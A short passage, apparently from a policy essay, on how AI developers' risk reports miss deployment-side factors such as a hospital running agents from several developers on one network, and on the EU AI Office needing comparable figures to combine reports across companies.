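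Neither document can cover what happens at the customer's end. A hospital may run agents from three developers on one network, with permissions that none of the developers knows about. The developers can supply the failure rates and the worst plausible harm, but the hospital has to fill in its own rows for reach and vulnerability, including whether anyone has recently tried to restore the backups. Someone also has to combine the developers' reports to assess risks that involve more than one company. The EU's AI Office could start now, since it receives reports from every company that signed the code, but it would need figures in comparable units, which the code does not require.
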